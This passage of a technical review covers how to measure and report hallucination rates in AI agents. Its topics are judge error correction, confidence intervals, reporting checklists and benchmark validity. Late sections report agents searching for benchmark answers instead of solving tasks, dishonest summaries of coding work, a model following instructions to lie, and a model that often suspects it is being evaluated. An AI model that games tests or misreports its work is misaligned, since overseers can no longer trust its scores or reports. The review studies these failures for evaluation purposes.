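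On AFTraj, a dataset with both inserted and natural failures, a similar classifier and GPT-4.1 each located 50.3% of the failures. But the classifier located 65.7% of the inserted failures and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 located 48.1% and 54.5%. A team that validates judges only on inserted errors could therefore choose the wrong judge. MIRAGE-Bench largely avoids this problem because its researchers edit the situation and let the tested model produce any hallucination itself. A team that inserts errors should report the judge's results on inserted and natural failures separately.

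### Correcting the rate

Once a team knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the hallucination rate. The judge flags hallucinated cases at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and faithful cases at a rate of 1 − specificity. The observed rate is therefore:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

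*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The formula works only if the judge does better than random guessing, an assumption that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states explicitly. If the judge flagged faithful and hallucinated cases at the same rate, the denominator would be zero.

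GPT-4o's observed hallucination rate on MIRAGE-Bench was 0.339, and the sensitivity of o4-mini was about 0.79. The specificity has to be assumed because Zhang and colleagues do not report it:

- If specificity is 0.90, the true rate is (0.339 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.79 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.35.
- If specificity is 0.80, the true rate is (0.339 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.79 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.24.

The published accuracy limits how low o4-mini's specificity can be. Of the 39 cases on which o4-mini and people disagreed, about 12 were hallucinations that it missed. The other 27 or so were among about 105 cases that people did not consider hallucinated. If o4-mini wrongly called all 27 hallucinated, its specificity was 0.74; if it only confused "incomplete" with "faithful" in those cases, its specificity was 1. GPT-4o's true hallucination rate could therefore be from about 15% to 43%, even before allowing for chance. Zhang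 and colleagues could narrow this range by publishing the full table of human and judge scores, without collecting any new labels.

The corrected rate is also uncertain because people label only a sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that takes this into account. Let r be the observed rate over N cases and h the corrected rate. Let Se and Sp be the sensitivity and specificity, measured on m₁ hallucinated and m₀ faithful cases. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the 95% interval is h ± 1.96 × √V, where:

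V = [r(1 − r)/N + h² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − h)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Judging more cases shrinks only the first term in the square brackets. The other two depend on how many cases people have labelled. In the example with a specificity of 0.90, with 55 hallucinated and 105 other cases labelled, those two terms alone give a margin of about 8 points either way. The true rate would be somewhere between 27% and 42%, however many cases o4-mini judged.

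The interval must also allow for cases that resemble one another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model's sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity was 91/94. To get an interval, the study recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times, each time drawing new random sets of papers and judge errors based on the original data. It drew whole papers because pairs from the same paper are related. For the same reason, a team using MIRAGE-Bench should draw an original snapshot together with its variants.

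### How many cases people have to label

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels make the whole interval narrower than 10 points. But the corrected rate in that example is zero, so the interval can extend only upward. A benchmark with a higher hallucination rate will usually need more labels.

By the formula above, a team using a judge with a sensitivity of 0.79 and a specificity of 0.90 needs about 380 human labels, split evenly between hallucinated and faithful cases, to estimate a true rate of 35% to within 5 points. This assumes an unlimited number of judged cases. Without the judge, people could label a random sample of about 350 cases and get the same precision, so using this judge to score a single model saves no human work. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, about 100 labels would be enough.

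Lee and colleagues calculate that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85% for the judge to beat human labelling alone, and higher still when the true rate is far from one half. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

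A weaker judge can still save work if the team reuses the human labels that measure its errors. Having people score ten models separately would take about 3,500 labels, but measuring the judge's errors once and applying the result to all ten would take only about 380. This is valid only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on every model.

### When the judge's errors depend on the model

Suppose two models both hallucinate in 30% of cases. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.79 for both, but a specificity of 0.90 for model A and 0.80 for model B, perhaps because B's explanations are less clear. The observed rates are 30.7% for A and 37.7% for B. If the team corrects both rates using A's specificity, A's becomes 30% but B's becomes 40%. The correction widens the gap from 7 points to 10, even though the true rates are equal.

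Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case in biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but scores from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened this false gap to 33 points. The judge was little better than chance on Gemma's answers, where sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model avoided a confident wrong answer, but the uncertainty interval was too wide to be useful.

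Fiedler got better results from prediction-powered inference, a method that starts with the human labels for one model and uses the judge to adjust them. In its simplest form:

true = human rate on the sample + judge's rate on all cases − judge's rate on the sample

If people find hallucinations in 30% of a sample and the judge flags 36% of it, the judge's rate for all cases is lowered by 6 percentage points, so 34% becomes 28%. Fiedler used a refined version of this method that gives the judge less weight when it is unreliable. In biology, the refined version correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

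Prediction-powered inference also needs a labelled sample with the same mix of cases as the full test. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased when the share of positive cases differs between the two. The Rogan–Gladen formula stays unbiased in that situation, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. MIRAGE-Bench's 160 cases are balanced across the three scores, so they would need weighting before being used for prediction-powered inference.

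Favouritism is one reason a judge's errors might depend on the model being judged. *trajectory-judge* lists "self-preference" among the known biases of LLM judges, along with preferences for longer answers and for answers in a certain position. MIRAGE-Bench may have this bias because its judge, o4-mini, comes from OpenAI, as do two of the models the benchmark ranks. The comparison with judges from Anthropic and Google does not rule this out, because a judge could favour models from its own developer, be stricter with other models, and still have the same overall accuracy as the other judges.

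The results that Lù and colleagues report for a GPT-4o judge show how to start looking. These are success rates on WebArena:

| Agent | According to experts | According to the GPT-4o judge | Overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 9.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 7.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 5.2 points |

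The judge ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, although the experts put Qwen 9 points behind. The judge's errors clearly depended on which agent it was scoring, but they didn't favour its own model. In Fiedler's biology test, a Gemma 4 judge also underrated Gemma 3, which is from the same family. Checks on a judge should therefore cover biases other than favouritism, some of which may be larger.

A table like this cannot prove that favouritism is absent, because some agents' failures may be harder to detect than others. To separate favouritism from differences in difficulty, a team can give the same labelled cases to judges from different developers. Suppose an OpenAI judge misses 25% of the hallucinations by OpenAI models and 15% of those by other models. If an Anthropic judge misses 24% and 14%, the OpenAI models' hallucinations are probably just harder to detect. If it misses 15% of both, the OpenAI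 judge is probably lenient towards OpenAI models. Hiding the model's name, as *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* did, is sensible, but a judge might still be influenced by a familiar writing style.

This comparison needs several hundred labels. With 100 hallucinations from OpenAI models and 100 from others, the OpenAI judge's 10-point gap would have a margin of error of about 11 points. A team that cannot collect that many labels can still score every model with judges from three developers, which requires no human labeling. If the ranking of two models depends on the judge, the team should not claim that either is better.

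## Scoring models and reading the results

A benchmark produces thousands of verdicts, but readers often see only one percentage per model. The choice of percentage can change which model looks better, even after the team has corrected for the judge's errors. Small differences between models may also be due to chance.

### What each metric leaves out

MIRAGE-Bench publishes two figures for each model. If n₀, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of hallucinated, incomplete and faithful actions in n cases, the hallucination rate H and the utility score U are:

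H = n₀ / n

U = (n₂ + n₁/2) / n

The judge awards up to 2 points per case, but the published utility scores never exceed 1, so they are presumably half the average.

H does not distinguish incomplete actions from faithful ones. U is 0.5 both for a model whose actions are all incomplete and for one that is faithful half the time and hallucinates the other half. Together, the two scores give the share of faithful actions, 2U + H − 1.

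On ill-specified instructions, for example, DeepSeek-reasoner hallucinated in 5.3% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 20.3%, but their utility scores were 0.518 and 0.605. These scores imply that DeepSeek-reasoner was faithful in only about 9% of cases and Claude in about 41%. Most of DeepSeek-reasoner's actions were "incomplete", meaning neither clearly right nor clearly invented. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek-reasoner did not finish the whole benchmark, but it shows that ranking models by hallucination rate alone can favor one that seldom does the right thing.

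LexAgentHallu's main measure, hallucination frequency, is the share of runs with at least one type of error. It counts a run with one type of error the same as a run with ten. Zhou and colleagues therefore add hallucination density, which is the number of error types found in a run divided by the number of possible types, averaged over all runs. They calculate both measures separately for legal errors and process errors.

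Dividing density by frequency gives the average share of possible error types in a faulty run, because runs without errors add nothing to the density. In the LawThinker scaffold, GPT-5.4 made process errors in fewer runs than Gemini 3.1 Pro (46% compared with 63%), but the faulty runs of both models contained on average about 37% of the possible types (0.172/0.462 and 0.233/0.627).

Density is limited too, because it counts types of error rather than individual errors. An agent that invents five statutes gets the same score as one that invents a single statute. Zhou and colleagues also describe the denominator in two ways, as the number of types that apply to the case and as the number of types in the layer. If ten of the 19 types of legal error apply to a case, a run with three types would have a density of 30% with the first denominator and 16% with the second.

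Their right-answer-wrong-reason rate is the share of correct answers whose runs contain an error:

P(at least one error | correct answer)

This rate shows how often checking only the answer would miss a problem. But each model is scored only on the questions it got right, so the set of questions differs between models, and the rate can be unstable for a model with few correct answers. Any wrong answer keys that the experts missed would also raise the rate, since an agent that matches a wrong key has probably misstated the law.

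None of these measures reflects harm, so sorting a list by the wrong column counts as much as sending a password to the wrong person. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models that work with images, finds that a plain hallucination rate also varies with how much a model writes. It recommends reporting the rate with a breakdown by type and a severity score.

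The hallucination rate also depends on the unit counted, as with the denominators of HalluHard and AA-Omniscience. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) tests agents that look for insights in databases, and measures the share of insights that are true but that the agent could not have derived from the data it saw. Most models scored zero and the rest stayed below 5%. If one of an agent's 50 insights is unsupported, its rate is 2% by this measure, but LexAgentHallu's frequency counts the whole run as hallucinated.

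### Adding the cost

An agent can often reduce its hallucination rate by spending more, for example by rereading the page before every click. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *The Cost of Knowing*, argue that rankings should take this into account. They propose a Q-Score, which for N tasks is:

Q = (1/N) × Σ (αHᵢ − βPᵢ)

Here H is a factuality score from 0 to 1, unlike the H above, and P is a penalty for tokens, calls to the model, rounds of review and running time. The weights α and β set how much the factuality score and the penalty count. Li and colleagues used α = 1 and β = 0.01 for their main experiments, in which agents summarised about 800 news passages.

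In the main example, two agents swap ranks when they are compared by Q-Score instead of factuality. An agent with "Best-of-4", a method that uses extra computing for repeated attempts, had a factuality score of 0.9169. Another agent scored 0.9103 with less than a quarter of the tokens, and its published Q-Score was higher, 0.5217 compared with 0.5169.

The Q-Scores don't match the formula, however. They subtract the full published penalties (about 0.39 for the cheaper agent and apparently 0.40 for Best-of-4) instead of multiplying them by 0.01. With the stated β of 0.01, Best-of-4 would score higher, at about 0.913 to 0.906. The cheaper agent would come out ahead only if β were at least about 0.58.

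The results for other weights have the same problem. Li and colleagues write that the reversal disappears at β = 0, where cost should not count, but their table still subtracts the full penalty and puts the less factual agent ahead. On SimpleQA, the set of factual questions, the published scores follow the formula with β = 0.01, and the more accurate agent won both matches.

The penalty is also relative, because it divides each agent's costs by the highest in the same match. An agent tested alone is therefore always treated as having the highest costs. Best-of-1 and Best-of-4 received the same penalty of 0.40, although Best-of-4 used almost four times as many tokens. If they had been in the same match, and the four kinds of cost counted equally, Best-of-1's penalty would have been about 0.10. The ranking would then reverse at a weight of about 0.02, so the result depends heavily on both the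 weight and the method of normalisation.

A shared benchmark should publish the hallucination rate and the cost per task separately, so that users can combine them. Suppose model A costs $0.10 per task and hallucinates in 5% of tasks, while model B costs $0.50 and hallucinates in 4%. Over 100 tasks, B costs $40 more and hallucinates in one fewer task on average. B is worth the extra money if an average hallucination does more than $40 of damage. A company using the model can estimate that damage better than the benchmark's designers can.

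### How many cases there really are

The usual margin of error assumes that every case is independent, but variants of the same snapshot are not.

Suppose a benchmark has 400 snapshots, made up of 100 groups of four variants, and a model hallucinates in 34% of them. Let ρ be the correlation between verdicts in the same group and m the number of variants per group. The number of independent cases that would give the same precision is:

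n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, this is 400 / 2.5 = 160. A correlation of 0.5 means that after failing one variant, the model has a 67% chance of failing another from the same group, compared with 34% for a variant from a different group. The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 / 160) = 0.073

The true margin is therefore about 7 points either way. A team that treated the 400 snapshots as independent would report about 5.

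Adding variants narrows this margin only slightly. Doubling the benchmark to 800 snapshots by writing eight variants per group would raise the effective number of cases only from 160 to 178. Doubling the number of groups instead would raise it to 320. A team with a fixed budget should therefore look for new situations before writing more variants of the ones it has.

A team can calculate the standard error without estimating ρ. It calculates the hallucination rate within each group, takes the standard deviation of the 100 group rates and divides it by √100. The result already accounts for the correlation. The same method works with repeated runs if the team first averages the runs of each case.

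### Comparing two models on the same cases

Testing two models on the same cases allows a more precise comparison than their separate margins of error suggest. Only cases that one model passes and the other fails help show which is better.

Suppose that out of 400 shared cases, model A alone fails 60 and model B alone fails 40. B's hallucination rate is lower by (60 − 40)/400, or 5 points. If b and c are the numbers of cases that only one model fails, the margin is:

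1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 1.96 × √(100 − 1) / 400 = 0.049

The difference is therefore 5 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points, which is borderline. An exact test also gives a borderline result, because a fair coin tossed 100 times splits 60–40 or more unevenly about 5.7% of the time.

The comparison would be less precise without the paired verdicts. If both models also fail another 80 cases, their failure rates are 35% and 30%. Someone who knew only these percentages would calculate a margin of error of about 6.5 points for the difference.

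This example assumes 400 independent cases. If they came in groups of four and the differences between the models had a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the margin would be about 8 points, and the 5-point difference could easily be due to chance. Readers can check this only if the benchmark publishes the verdict and group for every case.

Testing every pair of models on a large leaderboard is also likely to produce false differences. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, so testing each at the 5% level would find about four differences on average even if all the models were equally good.

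### MIRAGE-Bench's results for 2024 and 2025 models

Zhang and colleagues report results for 13 models, none of which is current. Nobody seems to have published results for newer models, so these figures are best read as a record of which situations caused models trouble in 2024 and 2025.

The next table leaves out DeepSeek-chat and DeepSeek-reasoner, which could not complete the test. The averages weight the other 11 models equally.

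| Cases | Average hallucination rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unachievable goals | 54% | 41%, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65%, Llama 3.3 70B |
| Unexpected transitions | 42% | 21%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56%, Llama 3.1 and 3.3 70B |
| Out-of-scope queries | 39% | 32%, GPT-4o | 50%, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.3 70B |
| History with repeated actions | 37% | 23%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59%, Llama 3.1 70B |
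| Ill-specified instructions | 36% | 20%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49%, Qwen2.5-7B |
| History with errors | 31% | 19%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40%, GPT-4o mini |
| Pop-ups | 2% | 0%, six models | 15%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

Unachievable goals were the hardest group for ten of the 13 models, including all six proprietary ones. Most of the published rates for this group match a whole number of cases out of 140, so the group probably has about 140 cases. If those cases are independent, a rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is too wide to tell most of the models apart. Pop-ups caused almost no problems, at least in text form.

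No model was best in every group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate in three groups but the highest on pop-ups. An overall rate hides this difference, and including pop-ups makes every model look better. Unlike the published overall rates, the averages in the next table give each group equal weight. The table also recalculates these averages without pop-ups.

| Model | Published overall rate | Average of all seven groups | Average without pop-ups |
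|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-reasoner (incomplete) | 25.7% | 21.4% | 24.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29.0% | 27.1% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.8% | 29.0% | 33.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.8% | 31.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.4% | 31.2% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.4% | 32.0% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 33.9% | 32.9% | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-chat (incomplete) | 36.2% | 35.9% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.9% | 36.4% | 42.4% |
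| GPT-4o mini | 38.1% | 36.6% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 40.4% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.3% | 41.8% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.2% | 42.4% | 49.5% |

Removing pop-ups raises the averages by 2 to 7 points but leaves the models' ranking unchanged. It also widens some gaps, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o, which grows from 6 points to 9 because the pop-up cases were the only group in which Claude did much worse.

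### Did open models do nearly as well?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that proprietary models had only a modest lead over open ones. They point out that Qwen2.5-32B, which anyone can download, had an overall hallucination rate of 32.4%, compared with 33.9% for GPT-4o. This 1.5-point gap is too small to rank the two models, and it is weak evidence about open and proprietary models in general.

Without pop-ups, the seven open models averaged 41% and the six proprietary models 37%. Excluding the two DeepSeek models, whose results are incomplete, raises the open average to 44% and the gap to 7 points. DeepSeek-reasoner had the lowest rate of any model, but its results leave out some of the longest cases, which may also have been among the hardest.

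The gap between open and proprietary models also varied by situation. On unachievable goals, the five open models with complete results averaged 54% and the proprietary models 55%. On unexpected transitions, the averages were 50% and 35%. Proprietary models were apparently better at detecting that a page hadn't changed, but not at reporting that a task was impossible.

The claim is therefore fair for some of these models and situations, but too broad as a general finding. The proprietary group includes inexpensive models such as GPT-4o mini, and the open group ranges from 7-billion-parameter models to much larger ones. A comparison of such different models cannot isolate the effect of releasing a model's weights, and it does not show the gap between the two groups in late 2026.

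### LexAgentHallu's results by model and scaffold

Zhou and colleagues tested five models in each of three scaffolds: ReAct; Plan-and-Execute, which writes a plan first; and LawThinker, which adds a separate stage for checking legal sources. All three use the same set of legal tools, but LawThinker offers some of them only in the checking stage. Each cell gives the share of runs with a legal error, followed by the share with a process error.

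| Model | LawThinker | Plan-and-Execute | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1%, 62.7% | 88.2%, 64.3% | 87.9%, 61.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.0%, 46.2% | 90.5%, 66.6% | 90.3%, 60.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.6%, 75.4% | 89.2%, 82.9% | 87.5%, 74.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.1%, 86.0% | 90.6%, 84.4% | 87.7%, 73.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.4%, 93.1% | 92.1%, 85.5% | 94.4%, 82.3% |

The legal error rates are all close to 90%, and an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, has the lowest. Process error rates distinguish the models much better, but for most models they also depend heavily on the scaffold.

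The other three agents are versions of LRAS, a specialised legal model that works in its own scaffold. They made legal errors in 91% to 92% of runs and process errors in 58% to 61%. The largest has only 14 billion parameters, so its process error rate of 58% compares well with GPT-5.4's 60% in ReAct. But LRAS has only a search tool, so it has fewer chances to choose the wrong tool. It also made more errors of doctrine and application than the other agents. Zhou and several of the same colleagues also developed LRAS, so an independent test would be useful.

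Differences of one or two points at the top of this ranking deserve little weight, because the judge's mistakes could easily account for them. Gemini 3.1 Pro in ReAct had the lowest overall frequency at 89.0%, compared with 90.9% for GPT-5.4. The sample of 3,414 questions is large enough to separate the two if sampling is the only source of error. But three legal experts reviewed 1,395 of the judge's decisions and agreed with only 86.9%.

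The overall rate also depends on the mix of subjects. Legal errors occurred in 95% of runs on criminal procedure but 65% of runs on jurisprudence, the theory of law. Zhou and colleagues suggest that questions about procedure give agents more chances to misstate a specific rule or deadline. The same agents would therefore have lower error rates on a benchmark with more jurisprudence questions.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

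The average right-answer-wrong-reason rates, 68% for legal errors and 37% for process errors, hide different patterns in the individual results:

| Agent | Correct answers with a legal error | Correct answers with a process error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ReAct | 61% | 8% |
| LRAS, all three sizes | 66% to 67% | 10% or less |
| Qwen3.5-9B in LawThinker | 78% | 85% |

All 18 agents have legal-error rates between 61% and 78%. Zhou and colleagues conclude from this that legal errors depend little on the model's size or scaffold. But a judge that raises false alarms at a similar rate for every agent would produce the same pattern. Even with a false-alarm rate of 5% for each of the 19 types of legal error, the judge would flag 62% of flawless runs if the alarms were independent. The true rate may still be high, but to show how high, the experts' check would need to include the judge's specificity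 for each type of error.

The process rates are more informative because they vary so much. For GPT-5.4 in ReAct, the rate was 60% across all runs but 8% when it answered an objective question correctly. The gap may arise because process errors often lead to wrong answers, or because open-ended tasks, which are included only in the 60%, involve more of these errors. The judge is also given the correct answer, so it may flag fewer errors in runs that reach it. Publishing the rate for objective questions with wrong answers would remove the effect of the open-ended tasks, and hiding the answer from the judge would test whether seeing it affects the ratings.

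### Newer tests and system cards

Recent tests of related failures give mixed results on whether models still invent things that do not exist. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked 23 models about non-existent terms and entities, drawn from a collection of more than 60,000. Average hallucination rates reached 86.7% in some cases. Even leading models often failed to decline to answer, especially when the question presumed the thing existed.

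By contrast, *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, 2026) asked models for a metric that was missing from a long document. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so the scaffold may have contributed to its score. Even a perfect score on the 204 questions would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

Results on the two tests may differ because a model can check a document but has to rely on memory to recognise that a term is unfamiliar. An agent facing an impossible task is more like the model with a document, since it can see on the page that the field is missing. But it also has a task to finish, and the models that Cheng and colleagues tested often carried on with impossible tasks. High scores on document questions therefore do not show that MIRAGE-Bench's hardest setting has become easy.

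AI developers also measure these failures and publish the results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers two tests of what Anthropic calls input hallucination. One uses requests that need a tool the model does not have, and the other uses requests that refer to missing content. Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of cases in the first test and 93.8% in the second, compared with 61.8% and 80.8% for the best earlier Claude models.

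Earlier models had often written a fake tool call and result, as though a database or command line had responded. Mythos Preview instead said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. This is clear progress, but the model still invented something in about 15% of missing-tool cases. The tests are designed to provoke invention, so they do not show how often it occurs in ordinary work. They would also need matched controls with working tools.

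The closest figure for false claims that work is finished comes from the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries of its own coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Such a large drop is unlikely to be chance. However, a summary can be dishonest without claiming that unfinished work is done, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model falsely claims completion.

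In a later card, however, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to lie. Lying on instruction is different from hallucination, but a user who receives the false statement may not be able to tell which it is. If a shared benchmark included tests like Anthropic's, outsiders could run them on models from several developers.

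### The minimum a published result should state

Reporting only the best of several results can mislead readers even when every number is accurate. OpenAI stated in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", Forlini reported in Fortune. Suppose a model has a true hallucination rate of 10% at each of five effort levels, and each measured rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The lowest of the five measured rates will average about 8.3%. Taking the best score on each test can also combine results that no single setting achieves, such as high accuracy at one effort level and few hallucinations at another.

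Corrections should also be visible. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists the changes made two days after publication, including a correction to the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on one test. Without such a list, outsiders have to compare archived copies, as Forlini did for Astra.

A published hallucination rate should come with at least the following information. The example entries are for an invented model tested on 100 situations with four variants each.

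| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition and unit | Share of next actions that contradict or go beyond the agent's context |
| Model and set-up | Exact model version, effort level, scaffold version and dates of the runs |
| Cases | 400 snapshots from 100 situations, five runs each; all situations found in failed runs |
| Raw counts | 680 hallucinated, 420 incomplete and 900 faithful actions |
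| Rate and margin | 34%, with a margin of 7 points based on the 100 situations |
| Results by failure type | Rate, number of cases and margin for each type |
| Judge | Sensitivity 102/120 and specificity 112/120; corrected rate 35%, with a margin of about 10 points |
| Matched controls | Model wrongly refused 9 of 100 possible tasks |
| Unfinished cases | 6 additional snapshots exceeded the model's input limit |
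| Cost | $0.04 and 11 seconds per action |
| Comparison with another model | Other model's rate 5 points lower on the same cases, with a margin of 8 points |
| Selection and changes | Every setting tried, with its result, and a dated list of corrections |

With this information, a reader could see that the invented model's rate is uncertain and that the other model's apparent lead may be due to chance. Releasing the verdict for each case would also let other teams recalculate these figures, except the cost.

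## Keeping a shared benchmark valid as models change

A fully documented result can still mislead if the benchmark is no longer valid. The cases and scoring rules stay fixed while the models change. An error in the benchmark that once affected few runs can later cause most of the remaining failures, and newer models may find ways to pass that older ones missed. Most of the evidence on this comes from benchmarks of task success, and only part of it applies to hallucination tests.

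### Errors in tasks and scoring

ScienceAgentBench is a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. One of its instructions told the agent to analyse a certain file of heart recordings, but the reference solution used a different file. Another asked for drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the scoring script looked for drug names. Both errors had survived several rounds of expert review. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, describe how they found them with BenchGuard, a program that gives a language model every part of a task and asks where the parts disagree. It sorts defects into 14 kinds:

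| Part of the task | Kinds of defect | Possible equivalent in a hallucination test |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Wrong method, wrong handling of data, wrong output format | The key says a column is missing, but it is on the page |
| Scoring | Bias towards one valid approach, checking something the task did not ask for, overlooking valid forms of output, wrong numerical tolerance, ignoring legitimate randomness | The rubric has no score for an agent that admits ignorance and then searches |
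| Instruction | Missing information, contradictions, an impossible task | The task happens to answer a question meant to be unanswerable |
| Environment | Missing or conflicting software, wrong file paths, unavailable resources | The chat program fails to load a colleague's reply |

People confirmed only some of what BenchGuard flagged. ScienceAgentBench's developers confirmed 12 defects, but BenchGuard had helped find them, so they cannot be used to measure how many it misses. BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, offers a better test because experts had independently corrected 17 of 50 tasks, fixing 24 issues. Five models running BenchGuard found 20 of the 24 between them, and the best single model found 13.

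About two-thirds of the five models' 383 flags were of little use. Only 111 matched an expert's correction at least partly. Tu and colleagues sorted the other 272 and judged that 24 pointed to serious inconsistencies, all in the same five tasks, though they don't count these as confirmed. In one of the five, the reference solution silently dropped two samples, an error that all five models flagged and the experts had missed. The audit was still good value, because it cost less than $15 and sorting the unmatched flags took under an hour.

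Repairs can change scores in either direction. After the ScienceAgentBench team fixed its tasks, four of five published scores rose by 0.3 to 2.0 points and one fell by 1.9, enough to reorder models that were close together. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard reports that safety and predictability scores improved for almost every model after it removed tasks with grading errors.

An auditor of hallucination tests would need different instructions. BenchGuard lists an impossible task as a defect, but MIRAGE-Bench's unachievable goals are impossible by design, so BenchGuard would probably flag every one. The auditor should receive the intended flaw with each case and check that it is real, that the agent could have noticed it, and that the case has no other flaw. For the "Heavy shoulder" case, that means confirming that the page has no such column. Nobody yet knows how well this would work,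 since Tu and colleagues leave benchmarks of web and desktop agents to future work.

### Cases that leak into training

OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to filter unreliable tasks out of SWE-bench, and in February 2026 it stopped using the benchmark to evaluate its leading models. Tu and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified as an example of how leaked tasks and faulty tests can come to dominate scores even after careful review.

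Agents can also look for the benchmark during a run. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) inspected their logs with the help of language models and found agents searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, instead of solving the task.

A model can easily pass a leaked hallucination case by repeating the expected response. For example, a model that has seen the "Company eye" task and its expected response can report a missing column without reading the page. Adding the column to the page would expose this, because the model would still report it missing. Matched controls like this one therefore test for leaks as well as for excessive refusal.

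Comparing public cases with hidden ones is the more general check, but it needs a large hidden set. Suppose a model hallucinates in about 30% of cases, and the benchmark has 300 public and 100 hidden cases, all independent. The difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about 10 points, so a leak that lowered the public rate by 8 points could go unnoticed. With 400 cases of each kind, the margin falls to about 6 points. The hidden cases may also be harder, which would produce a gap even without a leak. Models released before the public cases came out give a baseline for that gap, since they cannot have trained on those cases.

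A model may also recognise a test and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

### Scores near the limit

Automatic grading and the choice of scaffold can hide how close a benchmark is to its ceiling. On CORE-Bench, a test of scientific programming, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% by automatic grading but 95.5% after people checked the results. The model had also done far worse in the scaffold built for Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard than in Claude Code. The leaderboard's website, *HAL*, now lists CORE-Bench as solved.

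Errors in the answer key prevent a perfect model from reaching a hallucination rate of zero. If 8 of 400 cases wrongly count the right action as a hallucination, a perfect model scores 2%. Another model can score lower only by taking a wrong action in some of those eight cases. Once rates fall this low, people should read every remaining failure, which is practical because there are so few.

In 2025, MIRAGE-Bench's pop-up cases were already close to the point where a group of cases no longer helps to rank models. Such a group is still worth keeping to check whether later models start failing them again, with its results left out of the overall average.

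### Passes earned without doing the task

An agent can also pass a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. It may find the answer somewhere it should not have looked, or exploit a weakness in the scoring. Sometimes the scoring accepts bad work even when the agent has not exploited anything.

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such passes in 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks. Their method, HackDetect, uses a language model to read the task's rules, the run, the submitted work and the score. A run counts as positive only if the records show that the benchmark left a shortcut open and that the resulting score overstates what the agent could do.

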